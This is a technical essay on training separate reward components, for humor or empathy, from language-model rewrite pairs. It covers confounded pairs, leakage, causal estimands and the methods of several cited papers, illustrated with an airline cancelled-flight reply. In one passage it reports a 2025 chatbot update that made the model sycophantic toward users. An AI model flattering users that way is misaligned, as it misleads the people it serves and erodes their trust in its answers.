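# Can language-model rewrites isolate a single attribute for training reward components?

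## Reward components and the pairs used to train them

A reward model reads a prompt and a reply and scores the reply. Developers use the scores to train chatbots or to pick the best of several replies. The score usually represents overall quality as people judge it, but some developers also want separate scores for individual qualities, such as humor or empathy. Existing data for this is scarce, so they make their own. To score humor, for example, they ask a language model to rewrite existing replies so that only the humor changes, then train a small reward model to prefer the funnier version. The two versions form a rewrite pair. The method works only if they differ in humor and in nothing else that could affect the score, but language models tend to change other things too when they rewrite.

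### How a reward model learns

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt with two replies and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. In the usual design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a language model processes the prompt and one reply, and a single linear layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score.

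The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to preferences. It sets the probability that reply A beats reply B equal to the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With equal scores the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss over all the pairs:

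$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score would change nothing. More importantly, the label on a pair records which reply was preferred, but not why. If the chosen reply is warmer, longer and better spelled than the rejected one, the model can reduce the loss equally well by rewarding any of those properties.

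In *BiasReducer*, a method for editing reward models that favor superficial features, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write the linear layer's score as $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt and reply, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Subtracting one reply's score from the other's cancels the constant and leaves $w^\top(h_A - h_B)$. The difference vector $h_A - h_B$ contains everything the model represents differently about the two replies. As Liu and colleagues point out, a preferred reply may be both longer and more confident than its rival, and the vector then includes both differences.

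These mistakes matter because developers optimize chatbot output for a high score. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N replies and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Either way, a property that the reward model scores highly by mistake will appear more often in the output.

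### Why developers split the reward

A reward component is a part of the reward, or a separate small reward model, meant to score one attribute only. The simplest way to combine components is a weighted sum. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, a method for fitting a chatbot to an individual user, write a user's overall reward as

$$R(x, y) = \sum_i p_i \, r_i(x, y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $r_i$ the score for attribute $i$, and $p_i$ the importance of that attribute to this user.

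The case for splitting a reward into components is strongest in personalization, where data is scarce. Users in PRISM, a human preference dataset that Kim and colleagues used, supply 19.5 examples each on average, far too few to train a reward model from scratch. In their tests on synthetic personas, ordinary reward models trained on fewer than 500 examples stayed under 60% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Drift estimates only a few dozen weights on existing components, and it did better with 50 examples than the ordinary reward models did with 500.

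The weights can also be read attribute by attribute, unlike a single all-purpose score. One PRISM user said they used language models only for learning languages. Drift's estimated weights for that user were 1.46 for "concise" and −1.19 for "old-fashioned", the lowest, with "exclamatory" and "proverb" nearly as low.

A developer can change the weight of one reward component without retraining the others, but the balance between them is easy to upset. The ChatGPT update of April 25, 2025, which made the chatbot sycophantic, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its account of the update, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

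All three benefits depend on each component scoring only the attribute it is named after. If a "humor" component also rewards leaving out apologies, increasing its weight will reduce apologies too, and anyone reading the weights will draw the wrong conclusion about what the user likes.

### An inventory with overlapping entries

Kim and colleagues compared their own long list of attributes with five from HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates replies on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The five had more precise scores but predicted individual users' preferences less well, which Kim and colleagues attributed to their narrow scope. So developers have good reason to use dozens of components, including ones for which nobody has collected ratings.

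*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026), another personalization method, reuses Drift's attribute list as a vocabulary of 42 entries. They include styles (Formal, Concise, Vivid), tones (Direct, Empathetic, Humor), areas of expertise (Engineer, Code) and outlooks on life (Utilitarian, Hedonist, Pessimistic). Another entry, "Base", is the neutral prompt that Drift measures the other attributes against, but in one of EXACT's case studies the method selected it as one of three attributes describing a user's taste.

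Drift defines each attribute with a one-line instruction to a language model, such as "You are a humorous AI assistant", or the same line with "empathetic" or "emotional" in place of "humorous". These instructions don't specify how empathy differs from emotion. Yu and colleagues write that the attributes "are not mutually exclusive and may overlap in practice". For example, Formal often comes with Respect, Direct and Concise both encourage brevity, and Analytic may align with Engineer or Code.

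Neither method trains components on rewrite pairs, so the overlap costs them fairly little. Drift scores a reply by asking how much likelier a small language model finds it under the attribute's instruction than under the neutral one:

$$r_i(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, s_i)}{\pi(y \mid x, s_0)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the small model's probability, $s_i$ is the instruction for the attribute, and $s_0$ is the neutral instruction. EXACT appends the chosen attribute names to the user's prompt as keywords, so a redundant entry mostly wastes space.

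Overlap between these attributes is a bigger problem when training components than when prompting for scores. A rewrite that makes a reply more direct tends to make it shorter, so pairs written for Direct are partly pairs for Concise too. The argument for making pairs anyway is one that Kim and colleagues concede: prompting may not capture some attributes accurately, and data built for the purpose could allow more precise scoring.

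### Why the pairs are synthetic

An alternative is to collect funny and unfunny replies that people have already written, but these also differ in ways other than humor. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, a method for measuring what reward models respond to, give the example of a dataset in which the very negative texts also have more typos and sloppier formatting. Comparing average scores for positive and negative texts would then mix the effect of sentiment with the effects of typos and formatting. The averages could differ widely even if the reward model's scores didn't depend on sentiment.

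An ideal pair for training a humor component would be two replies to the same question with the same facts, length and politeness, one funny and one not. People have no reason to write such pairs. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) built *PrefPalette*, a system that predicts which comments Reddit communities will favor. They call this kind of isolation "nearly impossible to find in naturally occurring text", so they generate the pairs.

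Their procedure is an unusually clear example of the practice. They chose 19 attributes, including humor, empathy, politeness and ten cultural values. For each attribute, they took 100 comments from each of 680 Reddit communities and had Llama 3 405B rewrite every comment at five levels of intensity. This produced 340,000 synthetic comments per attribute and, since any two of the five versions can form a pair, 680,000 pairs. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model for each attribute, using the Bradley-Terry loss above.

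The requested levels, not human judgments, determine each pair's label, so a version written to level 4 counts as funnier than one written to level 2. Li and colleagues want each rewrite to keep about the same meaning, match the requested level of the target attribute, and leave every other attribute about where it was. They state that their approach "ensures that the pairwise differences only exist along the target attribute dimension".

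That is a strong claim to base on an instruction to a language model. In the paper's sample of supportiveness rewrites, the middle level has 18 words and the top level has 49, so length varies along with supportiveness. The small models ranked held-out pairs with 98.4% to 100% accuracy, but those pairs came from the same generator, so a component that had learned some regular side effect of the rewriting would pass that test just as easily. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly validate the learned attribute dimensions against human annotations.

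### A cancelled flight

A small example shows what is at stake. A traveller asks an airline's chatbot what to do about a cancelled flight, and the chatbot replies:

> I'm sorry your flight was cancelled. You can rebook free until 6 p.m. at the desk or in the app.

A developer building a humor component asks a language model to make the reply funnier and change nothing else. Back comes:

> Your plane has decided to take a personal day. Rebook free in the app before it changes its mind.

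The rewrite is a decent joke, but it loses the apology, the 6 p.m. deadline and the desk. The deadline is the worst loss because a joke has replaced it, so the traveller knows there is some reason to hurry but not when the free rebooking ends. A length check would catch none of these losses, since the first version has 20 words and the second has 19.

Humor is the target attribute here, the quality the rewrite is supposed to change. The apology is an off-target attribute, which the rewrite is supposed to leave alone, and so is the practical information. When an off-target attribute or the meaning changes along with the target, that is leakage. A pair whose two sides differ in something else that can affect the score is a confounded pair. (Whether a funnier reply ought to keep its apology is partly a matter of definition, and the developer has to settle it before counting the loss as an error.)

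The developer labels the second reply as chosen and trains on the pair. Which of these differences will the component learn to reward?

The pair alone cannot determine whether the component learns to reward jokes. Suppose its score is a sum of points for a joke, an apology, a deadline and a mention of the desk. One candidate scoring rule gives three points for the joke and nothing for the rest. Another ignores jokes and subtracts one point each for the apology, the deadline and the desk. Both put the second reply, which has only the joke, three points ahead of the first, which has the other three features. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that lead into a 95% preference, so both rules have the same loss. A chatbot trained with the first rule would make jokes, but one trained with the second would give curt replies that leave out useful information.

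More pairs help if the rewriter's side effects vary, because then the joke is the only thing the chosen replies have in common. If the rewriter drops the apology nearly every time, adding pairs doesn't resolve whether the chosen replies are preferred for the joke or for the missing apology.

### Measuring a reward model and training a component

Researchers use rewrite pairs for two purposes, and evidence from one does not automatically apply to the other. The first is measuring an existing reward model. The researcher keeps the model's weights fixed, scores both sides of many pairs, and looks at how the scores change. RATE does only this. Reber and colleagues say that language models change off-target attributes when they rewrite, and they treat this as bias in an estimate, to be removed by a better comparison.

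The second use of the pairs is training, where they change the model's weights. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used pairs for both testing and training. For each of five features, including jargon, vagueness and list formatting, they first took 100 queries and made pairs in which one reply had more of the feature. The models they tested preferred the more structured reply 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They then made further pairs, labelled the reply with more of the feature as rejected, and fine-tuned reward models on these pairs, after which disagreement with the human majority fell to 32.5%.

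Leakage affects measurement and training differently. If the rewrites with jargon are also longer, the measured effect of jargon will be off by some amount, and a researcher who suspects this can try to correct the figure. A model trained on the same pairs may learn to penalize length. The researcher then has no figure to correct, and has to think of the fault before testing the model for it.

Training on imperfect rewrites can still improve a reward model. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model upgrade or degrade answers on one aspect of quality at a time, such as factuality, and added the results to ordinary preference data. They call the rewrites approximations and note that other attributes may change too, so they also trained on pairs labelled as ties to teach the model to ignore such differences. Average accuracy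 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%. But their model judges overall quality, so it only has to pick the better answer. Training a humor component on the same kind of data is harder, because it has to pick the funnier reply for its humor and not for some other difference.

Liu and colleagues directly compared two ways of using constructed pairs. Their method, BiasReducer, uses lengthening and shortening rewrites to find the direction in a reward model's internal representation that corresponds to length, then edits the final linear layer to depend on it less. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same reward models on the constructed pairs mixed with ordinary preference data. On RM-Bench-Hard, which tests resistance to superficial features, the version of BiasReducer that combines several edits gained 8.3 points on average across five models. Fine-tuning gained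 2.0 points and made one model slightly worse. The two methods differ in more than how they use the pairs, and the aim was to remove a preference rather than build one. Still, the pairs were much less useful as training data than for locating an attribute inside a model.

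## Defining the attribute and what must stay fixed

Developers need to describe a good rewrite pair before they can call one faulty. "The same reply, but funnier" leaves open whether the funny version may be longer, whether it must still apologize, and whether sarcasm counts. Political scientists ran into the same problem in experiments where people read a text and then answer questions about it, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

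### One attribute inside a whole text

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether military service makes voters like a candidate more. She chooses a short candidate biography for each voter to read and asks for a rating from 0 to 100. She can't present military service by itself, because the biography also describes a job and a family and has its own writing style. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call such a property a latent treatment, meaning one that a researcher can change only by changing the text.

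*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) uses this example and adds a rule for determining from the text whether it has the property. This rule, called a "codebook function", returns 1 if a biography mentions military service and 0 if it doesn't. It can be a manual for human coders, a keyword search or a trained classifier. The paper contrasts this approach with the A/B tests common in industry, where companies compare whole blocks of text without trying to work out why one does better.

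A humor component also needs a rule of this kind, even if the developer never writes it down. Egami and colleagues say that no single rule is correct, because the right one depends on the question. They do ask that the label fit the texts, so that someone who reads the label and then the texts finds few surprises. If every funny reply in the training pairs is sarcastic, "humor" is a poor label for what the pairs contain. The wording of the rewrite instruction matters for the same reason. Reber and colleagues compare "more helpful" with "more helpful, providing additional relevant information or clarification", and note that changing the instruction changes which attribute the rewriter modifies.

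### The effect of the attribute

Causal inference starts from outcomes that could have happened. For a prompt $x$, let $Y(1)$ be a reply with humor and $Y(0)$ the same reply without it. If $R$ is a reward model's score, the effect of humor on this reply is $R(x, Y(1)) - R(x, Y(0))$. The two scores are called potential outcomes, because a dataset normally contains only one of the two replies. Averaging over many prompts and replies gives the average treatment effect:

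$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

This is one possible estimand, meaning the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The effect on the treated averages only over replies that already have the attribute, so it measures what funny replies would lose without their humor. The effect on the untreated averages over replies that lack it, so it measures what plain replies would gain. Reber and colleagues found that these effects can differ substantially, which is plausible for humor because people tend to put jokes where they work. Removing the joke from an answer about why cats sleep so much might make it much worse, while adding one to an answer about a cancelled flight might not help, or might do harm. A developer who only makes plain replies funnier is estimating the effect on the untreated.

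Someone training a component has no average to report, but the ideal pair is still $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for the same reply. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) points out that nobody can observe one text both with and without an attribute, because the text itself determines whether the attribute is present. For example, any funny version of the flight reply has different words from the plain one.

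Their solution is to define sameness by a list of features, written $\phi$. The list might include topic and length, or the numbers a language model uses to represent a text. The estimand then compares texts that match on the list:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}[\mu(1, \phi) - \mu(0, \phi)]$$

Here $\mu(a, \phi)$ is the average outcome for texts with attribute value $a$ and features $\phi$, and the researcher chooses which mix of features to average over. Differences not on the list of features in $\phi$ stay in the estimate, so "change nothing else" has no definite meaning until someone writes that list. A longer list excludes more rival explanations but makes matching texts harder to find. Ben-Michael and Branson generally recommend the long list, because a researcher can test whether matching texts exist but can't test whether the list omits something that affects the outcome.

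Developers also have to decide whether they want the effect of humor alone or of humor together with the attributes that usually accompany it. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) uses the example of movie scripts, where humor tends to come with positive emotion and optimism. The natural effect of humor includes the effects of those other attributes. The isolated effect is found by comparing funny and unfunny text with the same mix of other attributes. A studio choosing between scripts might reasonably want the natural effect, but a developer who adds a humor score to a separate optimism score needs the isolated effect, because the natural one would count optimism twice.

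### What has to be true of the pairs

Papers on text experiments group and name their assumptions differently. For rewrite pairs, there are five things to check before attributing the difference between the two texts to humor or empathy.

Readers have to perceive the intended change. A dry joke can pass for a plain statement, and "I understand how frustrating this must be" can sound caring to one customer and scripted to another. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, treat the perceived attribute separately from the attribute in the text, because perception can depend on the reader and on the rest of the text. Researchers can check for the intended change by asking people which version is funnier. Taking labels straight from the instruction, as PrefPalette does, assumes that readers perceive the change.

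The treatment should have one version, or a known mix of versions. In an example Egami and colleagues give from the biographies, "The candidate served in the military" counts as military service whether or not the next sentence mentions a dishonorable discharge. "Funnier" likewise covers puns, sarcasm, absurdity and self-mockery, and readers may like some and hate others. A mix is acceptable if the developer states it and it resembles the humor that the component will later score. Empathy also has versions, such as naming the feeling, describing a similar experience or offering help, and a rewriter may use one nearly every time.

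Ignorability requires that, apart from the attribute itself, the compared texts do not differ in anything that affects the outcome, given whatever the researcher adjusts for. For the flight pair, this means that the missing apology and the missing deadline must not affect the score, which is a strong assumption.

Overlap means that texts alike in all other respects can occur both with and without the attribute. Many replies from an airline desk could be funny or plain. But a message telling someone that a relative has died has no funny version that a sensible person would send, and the answer to "What is 7 times 8?" gives empathy very little to work with. Strict matching can cause the same problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call this the plausibility constraint: the more background details a scenario fixes, the likelier it is that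 no real case fits. Their example is a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal cases. (Overlap can also fail during statistical adjustment, if the numbers that represent the text give away which side has the attribute.)

Finally, the outcome for one text must not depend on the other texts in the study. A reward model with fixed weights that scores each reply separately meets this condition. Human raters may not, because they find a joke less funny after reading several like it. Egami and colleagues show that the condition also fails when a researcher develops the codebook function from the same texts and responses she uses to estimate the effect, since the coding of each text then depends on all the others. They recommend splitting the data, using one part to settle the definition and the other, only once, to estimate the effect. A developer would likewise adjust the humor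 instruction on trial replies and then keep it fixed.

### From the instruction to the attribute

Choosing at random which texts to rewrite lets a developer measure the effect of the rewriting. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 plain replies and picks 500 at random. A language model rewrites those 500 with the instruction "make this funnier and change nothing else", and a fixed reward model scores all 1,000. The random choice makes the two groups alike on average before the rewriting, so any difference in average score beyond chance must come from the rewriting. This is true however good or bad the rewrites are.

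But the lottery assigned an instruction, and the humor arrived together with everything else the rewriter did. Let $R(a, u)$ be the score of a reply with humor value $a$ and other features $u$. Rewriting changes the humor from 0 to 1 and the other features from $U$ to $U'$. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the measured effect in two:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(1, U') - R(0, U)]}_{\text{instruction}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(1, U) - R(0, U)]}_{\text{humor}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(1, U') - R(1, U)]}_{\text{everything else}}$$

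The experiment estimates only the left side. To interpret this estimate as the effect of humor, the developer has to assume that the last term is zero, which random assignment cannot guarantee. Rewriting more replies would make the estimate more precise but would not change the last term.

Of the two scoring rules for the flight pair, the one that rewards only jokes gives 3 for humor and 0 for everything else, and the one that ignores jokes gives 0 for humor and 3 for everything else.

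Fong and Grimmer make the argument with an invented example about political advertising. Negative ads lower turnout, but the size of the drop depends on whether the ad focuses on policy. A negative ad lowers turnout from 40% to 35% in one of these two groups of ads, and from 50% to 39% in the other. Each group contains half of all ads, so the true average effect is a drop of 8 percentage points. However, three-quarters of the negative ads belong to the first group, compared with a third of the other ads. As a result, a simple comparison gives 36% turnout for negative ads and 46.7% for the rest, which overstates the drop as 10.7 points even though every voter saw a randomly chosen ad.

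Real experiments have the same weakness. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text treatments from two leading political science journals. In 66% of the survey experiments, some other feature of the text could have caused the result. They discuss Valenzuela and Michelson's study of whether appeals to ethnic or community identity get people to vote. The comparison text asked people to recycle, so only the treatment text encouraged voting or mentioned the month of the election.

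The problem remains when a language model writes the texts. Imai and Nakamura warn that these models learn which concepts go together in real text, so an instruction to change one concept may shift others. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of a writing tool that makes a response more formal and also changes its punctuation, emotional intensity or conversational style. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) therefore separate the effect of assigning a text a label from the effect of the attribute readers perceive in it.

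In Fong and Grimmer's analysis, a text's other features don't bias the estimate of an attribute's effect if they are either unrelated to the attribute or have no effect on the outcome. Someone measuring a finished reward model can rely on either condition. For example, if typos don't affect the model's score, a rewriter that also corrects them doesn't bias the measurement.

I think the second condition is of little use in training, because the component is still learning how to react to typos, partly from these pairs. That leaves only the first condition, which requires that corrected typos, missing deadlines and any other unintended change be no more common in the funny versions than in the plain ones. Pairs that are good enough for measurement may therefore be unsuitable for training.

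### What readers infer

Even two texts that differ in a single statement can fail to isolate one attribute. Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. In the basic version of the survey, this statement also changed what people believed about all ten background facts the researchers asked about, including the country's religion, its oil reserves and its trade with the United States. People who read that the country was a democracy assumed it had other features typical of democracies.

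Dafoe and colleagues call the missing condition information equivalence, which means that the two versions must leave readers with the same beliefs about all background facts. Telling people to think of the situation in general terms did not help. Stating the country's trade and alliances reduced the differences in beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not about the others. The most effective approach gave the country's type of government an accidental cause. A gunman shot the president, who died in one version, after which the army took over, and survived in the other, where the country stayed democratic.

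The same thing can happen with a perfectly edited joke. A traveler who reads a quip about a cancelled flight may conclude that the airline isn't taking the problem seriously, or that rebooking will be easy, even though the edit changed nothing the reply says about either. "I'm so sorry" can suggest that the airline accepts blame and may pay compensation. If people rate the replies, these inferences affect their ratings. Asking readers what they believe will reveal inferences that a fact-by-fact comparison of the two texts misses. Dafoe and colleagues do this with placebo tests, which are questions about things the change should not have affected.

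### When the rewriting itself is the treatment

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by estimating the effect of the rewrite instead of the effect of the attribute. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, define the treatment as the operation that turns a text $W$ into a rewritten text $g(W)$. The effect is then the change in the outcome when a given model rewrites a text with a given prompt.

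One experiment used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the posts to make them angrier, and a language model judged whether the author was at fault. For comparison, the original posts were rephrased with their level of anger unchanged, so that both versions had been rewritten. This matched-control rewrite accounts for changes that any rephrasing would cause.

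This definition lets another researcher with the same model and prompt repeat the operation, without anyone having to agree on what anger is. But Guo and colleagues list as a limitation that making a post angrier may also change its toxicity. They would have no reason to call this a limitation if they cared only about the operation, because any added toxicity would be part of it. They also acknowledge that randomness in the model's output can produce several "flavors" of the treatment.

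An airline deciding whether to run every reply through a "make it funnier" step should measure the effect of the whole rewrite, including the deadlines it drops, because those are the replies its customers would get. Measuring the whole effect is also enough for training a reward component if the developer has read the rewrites and would be happy to reward every change in them, both separately and together.

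Most reward components don't meet that condition. The rewriter adds a joke and removes an apology together, but a chatbot trained on the component's score can make either change without the other. The effect of the rewrite is the combined effect of both changes, and the developer needs to know how each would affect the score by itself.

### Which changes belong to the attribute

Some changes ought to come with the attribute. Suppose a user writes that their dog died yesterday and asks how to cancel his insurance. The original reply has a typo:

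> Call the insurer with you're policy number and ask them to cancel.

A model rewrites it to be more empathetic:

> I'm so sorry about your dog. Losing him must hurt. When you feel ready, you can call the insurer with your policy number and ask them to cancel.

Acknowledging the loss is part of empathy, so if the developer held it fixed, there would be almost no empathy left to reward. Similarly, Fong and Grimmer count the tone of a negative political ad as part of the treatment rather than a confounder.

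The extra length is a consequence of adding empathy, since acknowledging a feeling takes words, and the reply has grown from 12 words to 26. The developer can let the length vary to get the total effect of empathy, including the effect of length, or hold it fixed to get the effect of empathy at a given length. Dafoe and colleagues see no formal problem with holding a consequence fixed, but it changes the question and makes the estimand harder to define. In a measurement study, accidentally holding a consequence fixed would remove part of the effect that the researcher wanted to measure.

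The corrected spelling of "your" is a rewrite artifact, a change that rewriting causes regardless of which attribute the developer asks for, and it is not part of any definition of empathy. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, which is one reason they compare a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite.

For training, it helps to ask whether the developer would reward the change if it came alone. A reply that acknowledges the loss but does nothing else empathetic still deserves some credit, while a long reply with no feeling or a cold one with perfect spelling does not. So I would usually balance length across the two sides of a training pair, even though empathy naturally adds length.

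"When you feel ready" is harder to classify. One developer may regard letting a grieving person take their time as part of empathy, and accept the pair once length and spelling match. Another may consider the pair confounded because the insurer could take its next payment tomorrow, so the phrase weakens the practical advice. The two developers disagree only about the definition of empathy.

Whether a change is off-target also depends on which component the pair is meant to train. The missing apology in the flight pair is off-target if the developer is training for humor, but an apology could well be part of the target in a pair meant to train empathy.

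A broad definition of an attribute can make almost any pair of texts appear to differ only in that attribute. Fong and Grimmer allow researchers to include another feature in the treatment when it can occur only with the attribute, but they warn that adding features makes it harder to connect the result to the original theory. For reward components, a broad definition also increases the overlap between attributes. For example, if "empathy" includes apologizing, reassuring and giving people time, it shares much of its content with "respectful".

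Some losses fit none of the three groups. The joke about the flight replaced the 6 p.m. deadline, but humor doesn't require leaving out deadlines, and a rewriter asked for a different attribute might have kept it. This loss is leakage, a fault of this particular rewrite. A good test is whether a competent writer could have been just as funny and kept the deadline.

### A specification for "humor alone"

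In the flight example, a competent writer could have kept it, but not easily in the same space. The original reply has no words to spare. Asking for a joke, the same facts and the same length all at once practically invites the rewriter to drop a fact. It is easier to let the funny side grow and add a dull clause of equal length to the plain side:

> I'm sorry your flight was cancelled; the plane will not be flying today. You can rebook free until 6 p.m. at the desk or in the app.

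> I'm sorry your flight was cancelled; the plane is taking a personal day. You can rebook free until 6 p.m. at the desk or in the app.

Both replies have 27 words, and they differ only in the end of one clause. The joke may still make the apology sound less sincere, so the specification has to cover what readers infer as well as what the text contains:

- The funny side has one joke that most readers notice, and the plain side has none. Wordplay and absurdity count as humor. Sarcasm and jokes about the traveler do not.
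- Both sides apologize once, in the same words.
- Both sides mention free rebooking, the 6 p.m. deadline, the desk and the app. Neither adds a fact.
- The joke itself may be informal. The wording outside it stays the same.
- The two sides differ in length by at most two words. If the joke needs more room, add a neutral clause to the plain side.
- Spelling, punctuation and layout follow the same standard on both sides.
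- Separate groups of readers, each shown one side, give similar answers about how sincere the apology is, how seriously the airline takes the problem and how soon the traveler must act.
- If no acceptable joke meets these conditions, leave the reply out of the training set.

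## Ways to write the pairs

Once a specification for humor alone sets what the two replies must share, a language model can write both from scratch or edit an existing reply once or several times. The method affects which unwanted differences appear between the two replies and whether they always appear on the same side of the pair.

### Two fresh replies

The easiest method, which needs no existing replies, is to send a chatbot the same question twice, once with a request for humor and once without, and pair the answers. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a careful version of this method in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* to find out how style instructions affect a chatbot's replies. Their neutral instruction gave the model only the topic of the conversation, and their styled instruction added one sentence, such as a request to be friendly.

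Judges can mistake length for style, so Cho and colleagues controlled for length. For each message, the model wrote five neutral replies without a length limit, and their average word count became the target for every later reply to that message, styled or neutral. Fixing the length meant that "concise", "detailed" and "short" could not be tested as styles. A single judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, then read each pair in random order and picked the reply that showed more of a given style.

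Neither reply is an edit of the other, so this method produces no rewrite artifacts. But the replies may also differ in content. Asked about the cancelled flight, the chatbot might send the traveler to the desk in the plain reply and to a phone line in the funny one. Reber and colleagues object to a similar earlier method, which prompted a model for kind replies, because nothing ensures that the two sides share their off-target attributes.

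As with rewrites, random differences average out over many pairs, but systematic ones don't. Cho and colleagues found many systematic shifts, where asking for one style also changed others.

### Editing an existing reply

Pairing a reply with its own rewrite keeps more of the content the same, and careful prompting can keep the edit small. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) changed replies along 15 attributes, one at a time, to see which changes would reverse a reward model's preference. They prompted a language model to first identify the words relevant to the attribute, then concentrate its edits around them. In their example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and the reply recommends revising bonding types and practising with a friend. The less helpful version only replaces the bonding types with "some things",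 and the more harmful one only replaces practising with the friend with copying from them.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added a check before the edit. A language model confirms that a behavior is clearly present in one of two replies and weak or absent in the other, then copies out the phrases that show it. The rewriter receives those phrases as anchors. On 50 pairs of replies, two judge models rated the rewrites from 1 to 10 for making the requested change and preserving the rest. Rewrites from a plain instruction scored about 9.4 for adding a behavior but 8.0 and 8.4 for removing one. With the check and the anchors, the scores for removal rose to 9.3 and 9.2.

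Even the examples that He and colleagues chose to print contain leakage. In one, a user asks why waves are always on land, and a weak reply ends by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The rewriter had to make the reply ask which type of wave the user meant, and it replaced the question about the moon to do so. The reward model's score rose by 2.5 points, but some of that gain may come from removing an irrelevant question. When the rewriter deleted a similar request from a better reply, the score fell by only 0.3.

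A more general problem with single rewrites is that only one side of the pair has been through a language model, so any rewrite artifacts are all on that side. Suppose humor is worth $\tau$ points to a reward model and the tidying that comes with any rewrite is worth $b$ points. Making a plain reply funnier then raises the score by $\tau + b$. Making a funny reply plain lowers it by only $\tau - b$, because the plain version gains from the tidying. If a share $p$ of the originals were funny to begin with, the average over all pairs is

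$$p(\tau - b) + (1 - p)(\tau + b) = \tau + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

With equal numbers of funny and plain originals, the effects of tidying cancel out, provided both kinds of original were equally untidy. This precaution is easy to take, and it makes sense for training pairs too. If the tidier text is the funny one in half the pairs and the plain one in the other half, tidiness doesn't predict the label. But if a developer only makes plain replies funnier, the funny text will also tend to be the tidier one.

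### Taking the attribute out

People find it easier to ruin a joke than to write one. *Reverse-Engineering Satire* (West and Horvitz, 2019) used this in an online game, Unfun.me, where players turned satirical headlines into serious ones. The game rewarded players for changing few words and for convincing other players that the result was real news. For example, a player can make "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species" serious by deleting only "Delicious".

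In *Getting Serious about Humor*, Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave language models this task and its reverse, turning serious headlines into satire. They judged the results partly by their value as training data. They trained a classifier to tell satire from serious headlines, using model-written headlines for one side and human-written headlines for the other, and tested it on pairs from the original game. Accuracy was 76.5% when GPT-4 had removed the humor and 69.5% when GPT-4 had added it. Training on the players' own edits gave 80.3%, compared with 66.3% for satire paired with unrelated news headlines, which is a good argument for closely matched pairs.

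Human ratings showed the same pattern. Annotators rated 10% of GPT-4's satirical headlines as funny, compared with 24% of those from *The Onion*, the satirical newspaper that supplied the originals. They rated only 3% of its unfunned headlines as funny, and were more likely to mistake these for real news than the ones human players had unfunned. GPT-4 also changed fewer words when removing humor (3.8 on average) than when adding it (5.5), so removal gave it fewer chances to change something else. These models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may well write better jokes.

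Horvitz and colleagues suggest that language models are good at removing humor because they favor probable words, which helps them replace a surprising twist with something ordinary. Even a simple program that swapped improbable words for likelier ones produced training data about as good as the best data made by adding jokes. This also suggests a likely form of leakage. If the serious version in each pair always has more predictable wording, a humor component could learn to reward any unusual phrase, funny or not.

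In He et al.'s study, by contrast, judges rated rewrites that removed a behavior lower than rewrites that added one when the rewriter had only a plain instruction. Those behaviors, such as answering the question before giving context, can run through a whole reply, while the satire in a headline often depends on one or two words. So whether removal is easier than addition probably depends on how much of the text carries the attribute.

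The simplest way to remove empathy from a message is to delete whole sentences. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, wanted to train a model to make peer supporters' messages more empathetic but had no large set of matched messages to train it on. They used a classifier to find highly empathetic sentences in messages from TalkLife, a peer-support platform, then deleted those sentences and paired each shortened message with the full one.

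Deletion causes no rewrite artifacts, because the original author wrote every remaining word. But the empathetic side is always longer, and deleting a sentence for its sympathy also removes any practical advice in it. In the reply about the dead dog's insurance, deleting the first two sentences would remove "I'm so sorry about your dog" and "Losing him must hurt" but leave "When you feel ready", which some developers would also count as empathy.

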